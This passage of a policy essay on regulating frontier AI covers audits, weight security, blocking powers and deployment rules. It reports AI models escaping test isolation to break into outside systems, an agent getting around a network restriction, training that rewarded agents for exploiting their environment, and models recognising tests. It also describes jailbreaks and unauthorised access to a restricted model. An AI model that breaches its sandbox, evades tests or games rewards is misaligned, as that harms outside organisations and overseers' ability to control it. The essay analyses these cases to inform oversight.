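Many safety rules take effect at release, but Amodei wants companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security each time they start training a frontier model or using one internally. Belfield proposes a written case for a training run, which he calls a safety case after the ones nuclear plant operators have to make. In it, the developer would set out what capabilities it expects and how it will protect the weights and test the model.

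Suppose a developer claims that its next model won't give a novice useful help with a biological weapon. Before training, the developer can only predict this, perhaps from an earlier model and some small training runs. A useful safety case would therefore specify when the developer will pause training to test the model, and which results would end the run. Without those commitments, the safety case is mostly a prediction by a developer that has already bought the chips and has a financial interest in going ahead.

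Companies can satisfy a paperwork duty without changing what they do. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that would be hard for a determined company to game. His example is Anthropic, which wrote one document to comply with California's law alongside the policy it had already written for itself. A law could deal with this particular problem by requiring a company to submit the document its managers use to make decisions, and by making it an offence to use a different one.

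The June draft would require large developers to hire licensed outside auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department, would certify the auditors, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

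An auditor who visited every six months would often find several new models already in use. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and two more models seven weeks later, on 9 November. The companies would also choose and pay their own auditors, which gives an auditor who wants more business a reason to be lenient. CAISI could instead assign the auditors and bill the companies.

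Amodei also proposes embedded evaluators, independent experts who work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee. Diario TI compares the arrangement to bank supervision. Evaluators who are there every day can see a training run as it happens, which they couldn't do if they visited only every six months. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit them, but Zvi reports that the laboratories have stopped short of full employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets. A statute could settle this by giving evaluators a right of access and making it a crime to leak what they learn.

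All this needs money and skilled people. The June draft gives CAISI $300 million over three years, or $100 million a year. The agency's whole annual budget would be less than the rental cost estimated above for a single 10²⁶ FLOP run.

### Keeping the weights from being stolen

Theft can undo every other rule on a model, because a thief who copies the weights can use them without testing or approval. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, stored at two bytes per parameter, take up only two terabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in under five hours.

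Belfield describes a five-level security scale from RAND, a research organisation. A company at the third level could probably stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees, but only the higher levels offer much protection against a capable state. No AI company had reached the third level when Belfield wrote in September 2024. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, said after the November 2026 elections that it seems entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing model weights from American companies. He offers no evidence that this has happened, but better security can be justified without proof of theft.

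Some protections are fairly simple. If a data centre limits all outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to ten megabits per second, copying those two terabytes takes about 18 days. If security staff notice the leak within a day, at most about 5% of the file will have been copied. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters and has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Fixing that many is a reassuring sign of effort, but it also means the company's systems had many vulnerabilities to begin with.

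Wiblin suggests that legislation could require companies to fix their security before they train more powerful models. The duty should begin before training because a model could be stolen before its release. Security is also one of the few duties that a regulator can check without deciding how dangerous the model is, for example by hiring a team to try to steal it.

### What a regulator can do about a dangerous model

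The laws and proposals differ most in what happens when a developer breaks the rules or a model turns out to be dangerous.

| Measure | Who it covers | Main duties | Strongest power |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and others that the Commission designates | Evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | Restricting or recalling a model; fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
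| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Published safety plans, risk summaries, incident reports | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | Similar to California's, with incident reports due within 72 hours | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
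| Federal draft of June 2026 | Frontier developers with at least $500 million in revenue | Published safety plans, audits every six months, incident reports | Fines of up to $1 million per violation per day |
| Amodei's outline | Frontier companies | Risk assessments before training and internal use, outside tests, embedded evaluators | Blocking a release, internal use or a training run |

Illinois's law belongs with the other two state laws. Hendrix cites analysts at the law firm DLA Piper, who think the federal draft draws on all three.

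The power to require information is the mildest, and the other powers depend on it. Under the June draft, developers would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. California sets the same deadlines and also requires large developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents and evaluate models itself.

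Fines work only if they are large compared with what a company gains by breaking the rule. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, and California's maximum fine for one violation is about one eighty-thousandth of that sum. A fine of $1 million a day for a year would total $365 million, still under half a percent of it. The EU's maximum fine rises with a company's turnover. For a developer with $50 billion in turnover, it is $1.5 billion, which most boards would take seriously. Amodei also wants companies to stay liable in court for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with the regulations.

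Neither California's law nor New York's lets an official stop a dangerous model. The EU's law lets the Commission restrict a model's availability or order a recall, but only in the European market. A company could keep training the model, and using it internally in California, while Europeans were unable to buy it.

Amodei's November proposal fills this gap. It would let the government block internal training as well as releases, which goes further than his call in June for mandatory testing on cyber attacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, reported in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). A training run is easier to interrupt than building construction. The developer can save a copy of the parameters, stop, and later continue from the same point. Meanwhile, its chips can do other work, including safety research.

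The standard for blocking a model is harder to draft. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that a confidential Anthropic draft, which Politico obtained in October, would have allowed a block only if a model threatened over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The June federal draft uses the same figures to define a catastrophic risk.

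These numbers set how bad the harm must be, but a regulator also needs to know how likely it must be. Almost any capable model has some chance of contributing to 50 deaths. With a threshold of a 1% chance over a year, officials might block a model that they would have to allow if the threshold were 10%. Two competent teams using current methods could easily disagree by that much. A law could require the agency to publish its estimate and its reasons. The estimate is unlikely to be precise, but publishing it would give a court something to review.

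Other proposals would limit deployment or capability. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Leadership Now Project, a business group, wants the government to be able to halt deployment of catastrophically risky models. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman calling for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw AI too powerful for people to control. Such a ban depends on a capability trigger for a system that doesn't exist yet, so it would probably need a compute limit or a pause at some lower level of capability to work.

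### Whether states can still act

The FRONTIER Act as introduced would, for three years, override state laws on how developers build AI models, while leaving states free to regulate how people use AI. Trahan is now reworking the bill and may proceed without Obernolte, her Republican co-author. According to Politico, as summarised by Lau and colleagues, the new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement.

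The change matters for the choice between regulating models and restricting data centres. The original bill would have stopped states from regulating dangerous training, but they could presumably still have refused permits to data centres, so Congress would have pushed worried states towards the cruder option. Amodei also wants federal law to be mainly a floor that states can exceed, and Wiblin wants California to act as a stopgap until Congress acts.

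### Tests that models recognise or outgrow

A power to block dangerous models is of little use if tests can't identify them, and models can often tell when they are being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) gave models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Later models may well do better.

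A model can recognise a test without cheating on it. But suppose a model behaves badly in 1 in 1,000 real runs, recognises 80% of tests and behaves well in every test it recognises. Testers would then see the bad behaviour in only 1 in 5,000 test runs. The search for rare failures described earlier would take about 15,000 runs instead of 3,000, and cost $16.5 million instead of $3.3 million.

Regulators can partly address the problem of models detecting tests. Embedded evaluators can examine how the model behaved in ordinary work, where nothing suggested a test. Researchers can also look inside the model for signs that it has detected a test, though the tools for this are still immature. Neither approach removes the need for a safety margin.

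Tests also become less useful as models improve. Once every new model scores near the maximum, a test can't show which one is more dangerous, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that similar scores may then reflect the test's ceiling rather than similar ability. A statute that names a benchmark will quickly go out of date. It is better to let the agency choose the tests and to require the developer to prove that its model lacks a dangerous capability. If a test is too easy to prove this, the result then counts against approval.

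Zvi complains that the major laboratories already test their models and let outsiders do so, but the results need not have any consequences. A law should therefore state in advance what a bad result leads to, such as a stronger safeguard, a delay or a block.

### When small developers catch up

Even perfect rules on the largest developers could fail if everyone else soon has equally dangerous models. Gundlach and colleagues argue that something like this will happen. They compare a "meek" developer, who spends $1,000 on every training run, with a frontier developer whose spending starts at the same amount and grows 3.57-fold a year. Both benefit from better methods (2.8-fold a year) and cheaper hardware (1.4-fold). They measure quality by loss, the average error in predicting the next token, which falls with effective compute C as

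L(C) = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Each further tenfold increase in C removes the same proportion of the remaining avoidable loss, so the absolute reduction gets smaller each time. Under the same equations, the frontier developer's advantage peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years, then falls to about 0.09 after ten years and 0.03 after fifteen. By then, rules based on compute would apply mainly to companies whose models were hardly better than everyone else's.

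However, the equations say something different about timing. The meek developer's effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year and the frontier developer's 14-fold. A level that the frontier reaches after s years therefore reaches the meek developer after

s × ln 14 / ln 3.9 ≈ 1.9 × s

years. What the frontier can do in year 5 takes the meek developer until nearly year 10, and the frontier's year 10 takes until about year 19. The lag gets longer even as the difference in loss shrinks. For a regulator worried about one particular dangerous capability, the lag is the number that matters, since it is the time available to prepare.

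The argument also assumes that models are trained to predict a fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain about models that learn from their own attempts at tasks or from synthetic data, as many recent models do. Their evidence from real models is mixed. Among models priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens, the best have been catching up with the best overall. When they instead compare models by size, a rough proxy for training compute, the gap looks constant or even growing, but they call that data inconclusive.

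Open-weight models are a more immediate concern than people with $1,000. Their developers have large and growing budgets, and some are in China, outside the reach of American law. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. That estimate is a year old and depends on the benchmarks used. If it is still roughly right, an American rule that keeps one frontier model off the market protects the public from that level of capability for only about three months.

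The Trump administration considered limiting open-weight models in July 2026, and Nvidia organised an open letter against the idea. Masnick (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that OpenAI and Google signed the letter after some hesitation, but Anthropic did not. Masnick thinks restricting these models would damage American AI more than the competition does. To deal with foreign developers, Amodei instead wants to stop shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China, block its remote access to data centres, secure model weights and crack down on distillation.

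Rules on frontier models are still useful. Frontier developers usually reach a dangerous capability first, so testing their models shows what will be cheap and widely available later. Three months' warning is enough to patch some software, and two years' warning would be enough to improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. A construction limit has the same weakness, because it slows the companies with the most chips while methods keep spreading to everyone else.

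### Arbitrary power over models

An official who can block a model can also use that power to reward friends or punish critics. In July 2026 CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the White House was dictating which companies could use the newest models (reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made those decisions themselves. The administration had also asked OpenAI to restrict its GPT-5.6 release. A White House official denied that the government approves private releases. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, describes the change as a shift of power from technology companies to the government.

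Libertarians have the most obvious reason to object to a blocking power. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) urges Congress to choose light-touch over heavy-handed regulation, and points out that any law has to survive a veto from an administration that prefers a light touch.

Amodei says blocking decisions should follow "a well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland doubts that any process can avoid contested judgements when risk assessment is so undeveloped. He still supports the power to block, because he trusts the companies even less to weigh the public's interest against their own.

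The July episode shows how a government might abuse a legal power to block models, but officials apparently exercised this influence without a statute defining it, and so without published criteria, deadlines or an obvious way to appeal. A well-written law could leave them with less discretion than they have now. It would have to require written reasons, give the developer a quick appeal to a court, and make an emergency order lapse after a few weeks unless a judge extends it. It should also bar the agency from considering the political content of a model's outputs. Protecting the agency's head from dismissal at will by the president would help too, if the courts allow it.

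Someone with the power to block a model could use it to decide which customers get a company's best model. A construction limit mostly avoids this risk, because someone who controls building permits can hurt a company but can't easily choose who uses its models.

### What the training pauses of 2026 show

Developers stopped or postponed training several times in 2026 without changing any data centre. In August, OpenAI began a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned run until the 28th. In September, it announced a wider pause after one of its agents got around a network restriction. Anthropic postponed pre-training its next model from November to January.

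*Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (The National, 2026) reports that no incident prompted Anthropic to delay the update and that the company will extend the delay if safety or security still falls short in January. Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 people are to follow.

A developer can stop a training run at short notice and stay in business, so companies could be slowed down even without a shortage of data centres. This also suggests that a legal order to stop would be practical, at least for a few weeks.

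Such a pause may affect a company's position in the race more than it delays dangerous AI. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, the resulting delay in dangerous capabilities is only two or three days, although he thinks this is slightly too low. Both claims can be true because a company may lose its place among its rivals in six weeks, but smaller-scale research continues at Anthropic during the pause, and most of what it learns will still be useful in January. Similarly, most of the computing freed from Astra at OpenAI in August went to other classes of model.

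Lifland expects much more from another of Amodei's proposals, a 60-to-90-day wait before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. He estimates that it would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five. He generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, and he stresses that both numbers are very uncertain. Even so, a rule on models seems able to delay automation about as long as a one-year national limit on construction, which was estimated earlier at two to six months. The delay would also probably begin sooner, and no construction would have to stop.

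The voluntary pauses are weak evidence about whether companies would obey such a rule. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pre-training starts. The delay is probably real, since a false statement about it in Anthropic's share prospectus would carry legal risk. But Anthropic chose how long the delay would be, decides when the work is good enough, and kept releasing products throughout.

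A company that pauses by choice also picks a time when pausing does it little harm. Its behaviour is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond if a regulator stopped its most valuable training run for six months while a rival was about to overtake it. Voluntary pauses also can't show whether a less cautious developer, the kind the law is meant for, would stop at all. To enforce an order against that developer, a regulator would need evidence from the chips that the run had stopped.

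## Drafting rules on deployment, inside and outside the company

A regulator can't easily tell whether a developer has stopped a training run, but anyone with an account can see that a model has gone offline. On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic withdrew it worldwide because of a government order. Deployment rules can work quickly when every copy of a model runs on servers that the company or its partners control. They do much less about harm during testing, when the model has no customers, and several serious intrusions in 2026 happened at that stage.

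### The case for regulating use

Anthropic made two products from the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong filters against hacking requests, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. A law that judged only the underlying model would have to treat both products alike, even though the danger depends on who is asking. A list of flaws in a program helps both a company that wants to fix it and a criminal who wants to break in.

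A model's risk also depends on how it is deployed. Purser, in Asterisk, cites the AI researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the view that government institutes must assess risks in the context of deployment as well as in the model. A model that can only answer questions is less dangerous than the same model with control of a company's servers.

If the law controls use, defenders can still benefit from a dangerous model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not release to the public without better safeguards. By 22 May, Anthropic and these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). With the model's help, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in a previous version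 with an earlier Claude model.

Most of these numbers come from Anthropic, but outsiders checked some of its separate work on open-source software. Reviewers, nearly all from six independent security firms, examined 1,752 reported flaws that the model had rated as serious. They confirmed that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were serious.

Fixing the flaws was much slower. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Many reports were recent, but some maintainers also asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Fable 5 reached the public about two months after defenders first got Mythos Preview. A rule that reserves a model for defenders should therefore come with money for fixing software, or the defenders will waste much of their head start. Anthropic has since said it will gradually move its own support from finding flaws to fixing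 them.

### How the tools work

In a staged release, a company gives a model to a few users, watches what happens and then admits more. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, first to organisations in its Daybreak programme and within days to paying customers and developers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but the company would not name them.

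OpenAI decides for itself when to give more users access to these functions. It also sees defensive security as a critical source of revenue, which gives it a reason to widen access early. A law could instead specify what evidence the company must show outside testers before each stage.

A staged release works only if the company knows who its customers are. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI while it is running, explains why identifying them is harder than checking who trains models. Few customers train models, and those who do rent large amounts of compute for long periods. A finished model receives enormous numbers of requests, many of them generated by software. A workable rule would place few requirements on ordinary users and require proof of identity and purpose for dangerous functions.

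The restricted release of Mythos Preview shows how customer checks can fail. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in April that a group without permission had been using the model continuously since its release, partly because one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group had apparently not used it for attacks, but still had access when the report came out. Customer checks should therefore extend to contractors and to individual users within each approved organisation.

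Filters, which the companies call classifiers, are smaller AI systems that examine requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Suppose a million requests include 100 harmful ones:

| Filter setting | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
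| Narrow: catches 95% of harmful requests, blocks 1% of harmless ones | 95 | 9,999 |
| Wide: catches 99% of harmful requests, blocks 5% of harmless ones | 99 | 49,995 |

The wide setting stops four more harmful requests and blocks about 40,000 more harmless ones. These rates are made up to illustrate a real trade-off. Many cyber defenders have found that frontier models refuse their legitimate requests, and OpenAI responded in August with a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 for those it had vetted, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Good customer checks therefore let a company keep strict filters for everyone else.

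Companies also train the model itself to refuse. On OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get around its rules on hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, a user who made ten would succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%

Closing the account after three attempts would reduce this to about 23%. Usage monitoring makes that possible because it looks for patterns across many conversations that a filter on a single request would miss. But monitoring requires the company to keep records of what its customers do. Anthropic holds customer data from Fable for 30 days, which it says does real harm to its relations with customers (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). A law that requires monitoring should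 also limit how long companies keep the data and what else they may do with it.

Incident reports let regulators and victims know when these measures have failed. The deadlines in current laws and drafts, which range from 24 hours to 15 days, mostly matter once someone at the company has noticed a problem. A company that never looks for problems will have none to report, so the law should also require companies to review the logs regularly.

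Liability lets victims sue after they have suffered harm. It gives companies a reason to take precautions that no official thought of, but it works poorly for catastrophes. A company with assets W that has a chance p of causing harm L expects to pay at most

p × min(L, W)

If a company has $50 billion and could cause $1 trillion of harm, it has a financial reason to consider only 5% of that harm. Compulsory insurance would raise that share somewhat. Liability also depends on incident reporting, because victims have to know what happened to them before they can claim compensation.

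### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Governments can order a company to suspend access to a model when other tools fail. The US government did this with Fable 5 after Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak, a way around the model's filters. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Gizmodo reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the order and that Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply. The order required a government licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users.

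The order relied on the export rules that the Commerce Department normally uses for goods such as advanced chips. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The department sent what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence. It cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia and China, and a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology. But the order covered foreign nationals from every country, and the letter didn't say which military-intelligence uses the models enabled, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

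The main legal question is whether a company exports anything when it answers a foreigner's prompt. There are two arguments that it does:

- An answer could itself be controlled technology if it contains information needed to build something the export rules cover, such as hacking tools.
- A foreign company could collect enough answers to train a copy of the model.

On the other side, the user never receives the weights, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. It has also said that potential access to technology doesn't count as releasing it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the government's authority plausible, while the Harvard Law Review essay calls it novel and uncertain. Rozenshtein also mentions that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access because they had not traditionally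 covered it, which suggests the existing authority was doubtful.

The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. Three days later the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

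The two sides disagree about how dangerous the jailbreak was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that every other model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but others can repeat such a test, and it is more specific than anything the government made public. If Anthropic is right, an attacker who lost access to Fable could have done the same thing with another model.

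The order led to a quick fix, but it also took Mythos 5 away from vetted defenders, and its terms covered foreign employees at Anthropic who might have helped with the repair. It didn't bar Anthropic's American staff from using the models internally. A narrower order could have given the company a few days to improve the filter while letting approved users keep Mythos 5.

A statute should give officials several such options and reserve full suspension for severe cases. Anthropic and its partners are developing a scale that could help define which cases are severe. It would rate a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone could use it, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. These are sensible criteria, but a public agency would have to set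 the final scale, because a company shouldn't write the test for its own suspension.

### Incidents that happened before release

Rules on customers can't prevent harm from a company's internal use of its models. In July, OpenAI models got out of an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The models were undergoing internal security evaluations with reduced safeguards, and an internal-only research model was mainly responsible, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

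After OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, Claude models had entered the systems of a total of three real organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models had been wrongly told that they had no internet access.

The table also includes the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview, which did happen after a release.

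| Incident | Date in 2026 | Stage | Rule that could have reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised group uses Mythos Preview | April | Limited release to partners | Deployment: checks on customers and contractors |
| Opus 4.7 breaches one organisation in four runs | April or later; found 24 July | Security test without release safeguards | Testing: proof of isolation, live monitoring |
| Mythos 5 breaches a security company; its code runs on 15 outside systems | April or later; found 24 July | Security test without release safeguards | Testing: proof of isolation, live monitoring |
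| Anthropic research model breaches one company | April or later; found 24 July | Security test without release safeguards | Testing: proof of isolation, live monitoring |
| OpenAI models breach Hugging Face and other outside systems | Weekend of 11 July | Internal security test with reduced safeguards | Testing: proof of isolation, power to halt the test |

The reported access to a Medicare portal also has to be classified by whether the agents were in training, under test or working for a customer.

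A release gate would not have affected the OpenAI research model, because the company never intended to release it, as OpenAI (2026) later explained. Requiring more tests before release wouldn't have helped either, since testing caused the harm. Testers switch safeguards off to measure what a model can do, so a law that requires such tests also has to set security standards for them.

The safeguards that companies use for customers might well have prevented these incidents. OpenAI says its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, and Anthropic says the same about its three incidents. Both companies have an interest in saying so, and only OpenAI mentions testing the claim. Still, their statements suggest that the law could prevent many such incidents by requiring either those safeguards or equally strong isolation whenever a model runs.

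OpenAI also had warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw models reaching the open internet, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. Better monitoring would not have changed that decision, but a law could require certain alerts to stop a test automatically, or let an outside evaluator stop it.

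Anthropic found the three incidents roughly three months after the earliest of them, because nobody had looked before then. Once it started its review, it identified all three within about a day. Neither of the two organisations it had reached by the end of July had noticed the intrusion. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, too few for people to find by reading samples, so a duty to review logs would in practice require automated searches.

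Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI's statement came ten days after the intrusion began and 24 days after the alert in June. Under a 15-day reporting deadline, it would have been on time if counted from the intrusion but late if counted from the alert. The law should count from the first credible sign that a model has reached an outside system.

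### Extending the rules to internal deployment

Drafters could answer the objection that harm can come before release by defining deployment to include a company's own use of its models. OpenAI already accepts much of this reasoning. In its account of Astra, it says that a capable model could cause harm without a malicious user, both during internal development and when customers use it. It uses similar monitors in both settings to stop unauthorised actions.

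The term "internal deployment" needs a careful definition, because an ordinary reader might think it means employees using a model for their work, which would exclude all the tests in the table. The EU's AI Act already shows the problem. Ansari cites a legal analysis which found that the Act covers internally deployed systems with only narrow exceptions, yet The Next Web reports that the Act's incident-reporting rules may not cover OpenAI's unreleased model.

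A clearer rule would apply whenever a model can run code or contact other computers, including during training and testing. The developer would have to check beforehand that the environment is isolated, monitor it while the model runs, and keep the logs. The rule would have covered all four intrusions during testing.

The rule would still leave some causes of harm unaddressed. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. Monitors might catch the resulting behaviour, but only a change in training would remove the cause.

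Anthropic has announced a narrower rule for itself, a 14-day wait before new models help build their successors. Two weeks would let testers run agents for six days, fix what they found, and run them again. This is useful because a model with hidden faults could pass them on to the next one. But the wait would not have prevented any of the intrusions, because the models involved were taking security tests. OpenAI continued its evaluation during the 14 days between the alert of 27 June and the weekend of the Hugging Face intrusion.

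The wait also slows AI development very little. Lifland estimated that a 60-to-90-day wait across the industry would delay full automation of AI research by about two months. If the delay scales with the length of the wait, a 14-day wait would add around 11 days, and less if only Anthropic waits. Companies can also keep using their previous models during the wait.

A legal version of the delay should last at least 14 days and end only when outside testers are satisfied, so that a company couldn't wait out the two weeks without doing the tests. Because this could put a company further behind its competitors than a fixed delay would, the rule would have to apply to all of them.

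Better training might eventually make some of these precautions less important. OpenAI built a test from the Hugging Face incident that gave models a chance to attack surrounding systems instead of solving their task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of runs without production safeguards, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test after it knew what had gone wrong, and models can often recognise tests, so relaxing the isolation requirements because of this result would be a mistake.

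### Models that nobody can recall

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours because users had no copy of the model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people store copies on their own machines, and an order to the developer no longer affects those copies. The R Street Institute objected to the Fable order, arguing that export controls work only where physical chokepoints exist. That argument is right about published weights but goes too far for a hosted model like Fable 5, since the company's servers were an effective chokepoint.

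Users can also remove many of the safeguards. Ansari finds that fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) can remove the protections inside a model, while controls outside it can remain in place. For example, a cloud company can refuse to host a dangerous model or monitor the customers who run it. Someone with enough hardware of their own avoids those controls too.

The Fable case shows how this limits a suspension order. Kimi K2.7 was one of the models that reproduced the disputed demonstration in Anthropic's tests. Its Chinese developer publishes its models' weights, so an American order to withdraw it would not have affected the copies already downloaded.

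The decision to publish an open-weight model is the last good opportunity to control it. Before release, testers should examine the model as an attacker would use it, with the filters removed and after some fine-tuning. Where possible, the developer should also offer the model through its own servers first and release the weights only after a few months without serious misuse. Open-weight models trail the frontier by months, so the delay would also give defenders more time to prepare. The rule would not constrain developers in countries that don't adopt it.

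### When capability depends on how people run the model

A test before release shows what a model can do with the amount of computing the testers gave it. Users with larger budgets may get more out of it. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of producing a working attack on each attempt, and the user can check automatically whether an attack works. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is

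1 − 0.999ᵏ

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

Testers who tried 100 times would probably conclude that the model couldn't do the task, while a customer who paid for 5,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed. This example assumes the attempts are independent, and repetition helps much less with tasks where the user can't recognise a good answer. It is easy to check whether a software attack has worked, which is one reason to worry about such attacks first.

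Ansari describes two other ways capability can come from use. Developers can give a modest model tools and a memory so that it can carry out long tasks it couldn't manage alone. They can also compress capable models to run on consumer hardware. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in one design might take only 10²⁴ in another that uses more computing for each answer, well below both the EU's and California's thresholds. No training threshold now in force counts the compute used to run a model.

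A deployment rule could require developers to state how much computing they used in their safety tests, and forbid them to give any customer much more than that for dangerous tasks until they have repeated the tests with more computing. Developers already measure usage for billing and could use the same data to enforce the limit. A customer could evade it by splitting the work between many accounts, so developers would have to look for accounts that act together. Long research projects in medicine or mathematics would need an exemption, or the limit would block some of the most valuable uses of AI.

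Much of the technology for such rules exists. Ansari rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or control running models, and finds that 15 use technology already in commercial operation. A second rater checked seven of the ratings, agreed exactly on five and was one step more cautious on the other two. But the top rating means only that a major provider uses the underlying technology, not that a regulator could rely on it against someone trying to cheat.

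Ansari finds the tools ready for a cooperative provider dealing with users of low or medium skill. That covers a lot of ordinary crime, which is a good reason to pass deployment rules now. None of the 20 tools is adequate against a government that runs the model itself, and a provider that wanted to cheat could lie about which model it was running.

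## Using data centres to enforce rules on AI

A provider that lies about which model it is running, or a developer that falsely claims to have stopped a training run, still needs chips, electricity and a building, all of which inspectors can examine. Data centres are therefore useful for enforcing rules on models and deployment, even if the law doesn't limit their construction.

### Why chips are easier to control than methods

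Most later proposals start from an argument that Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) made in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They list four properties that make compute governable:

- It is detectable, because large-scale AI often takes thousands of specialised chips in one big data centre with a heavy power supply.
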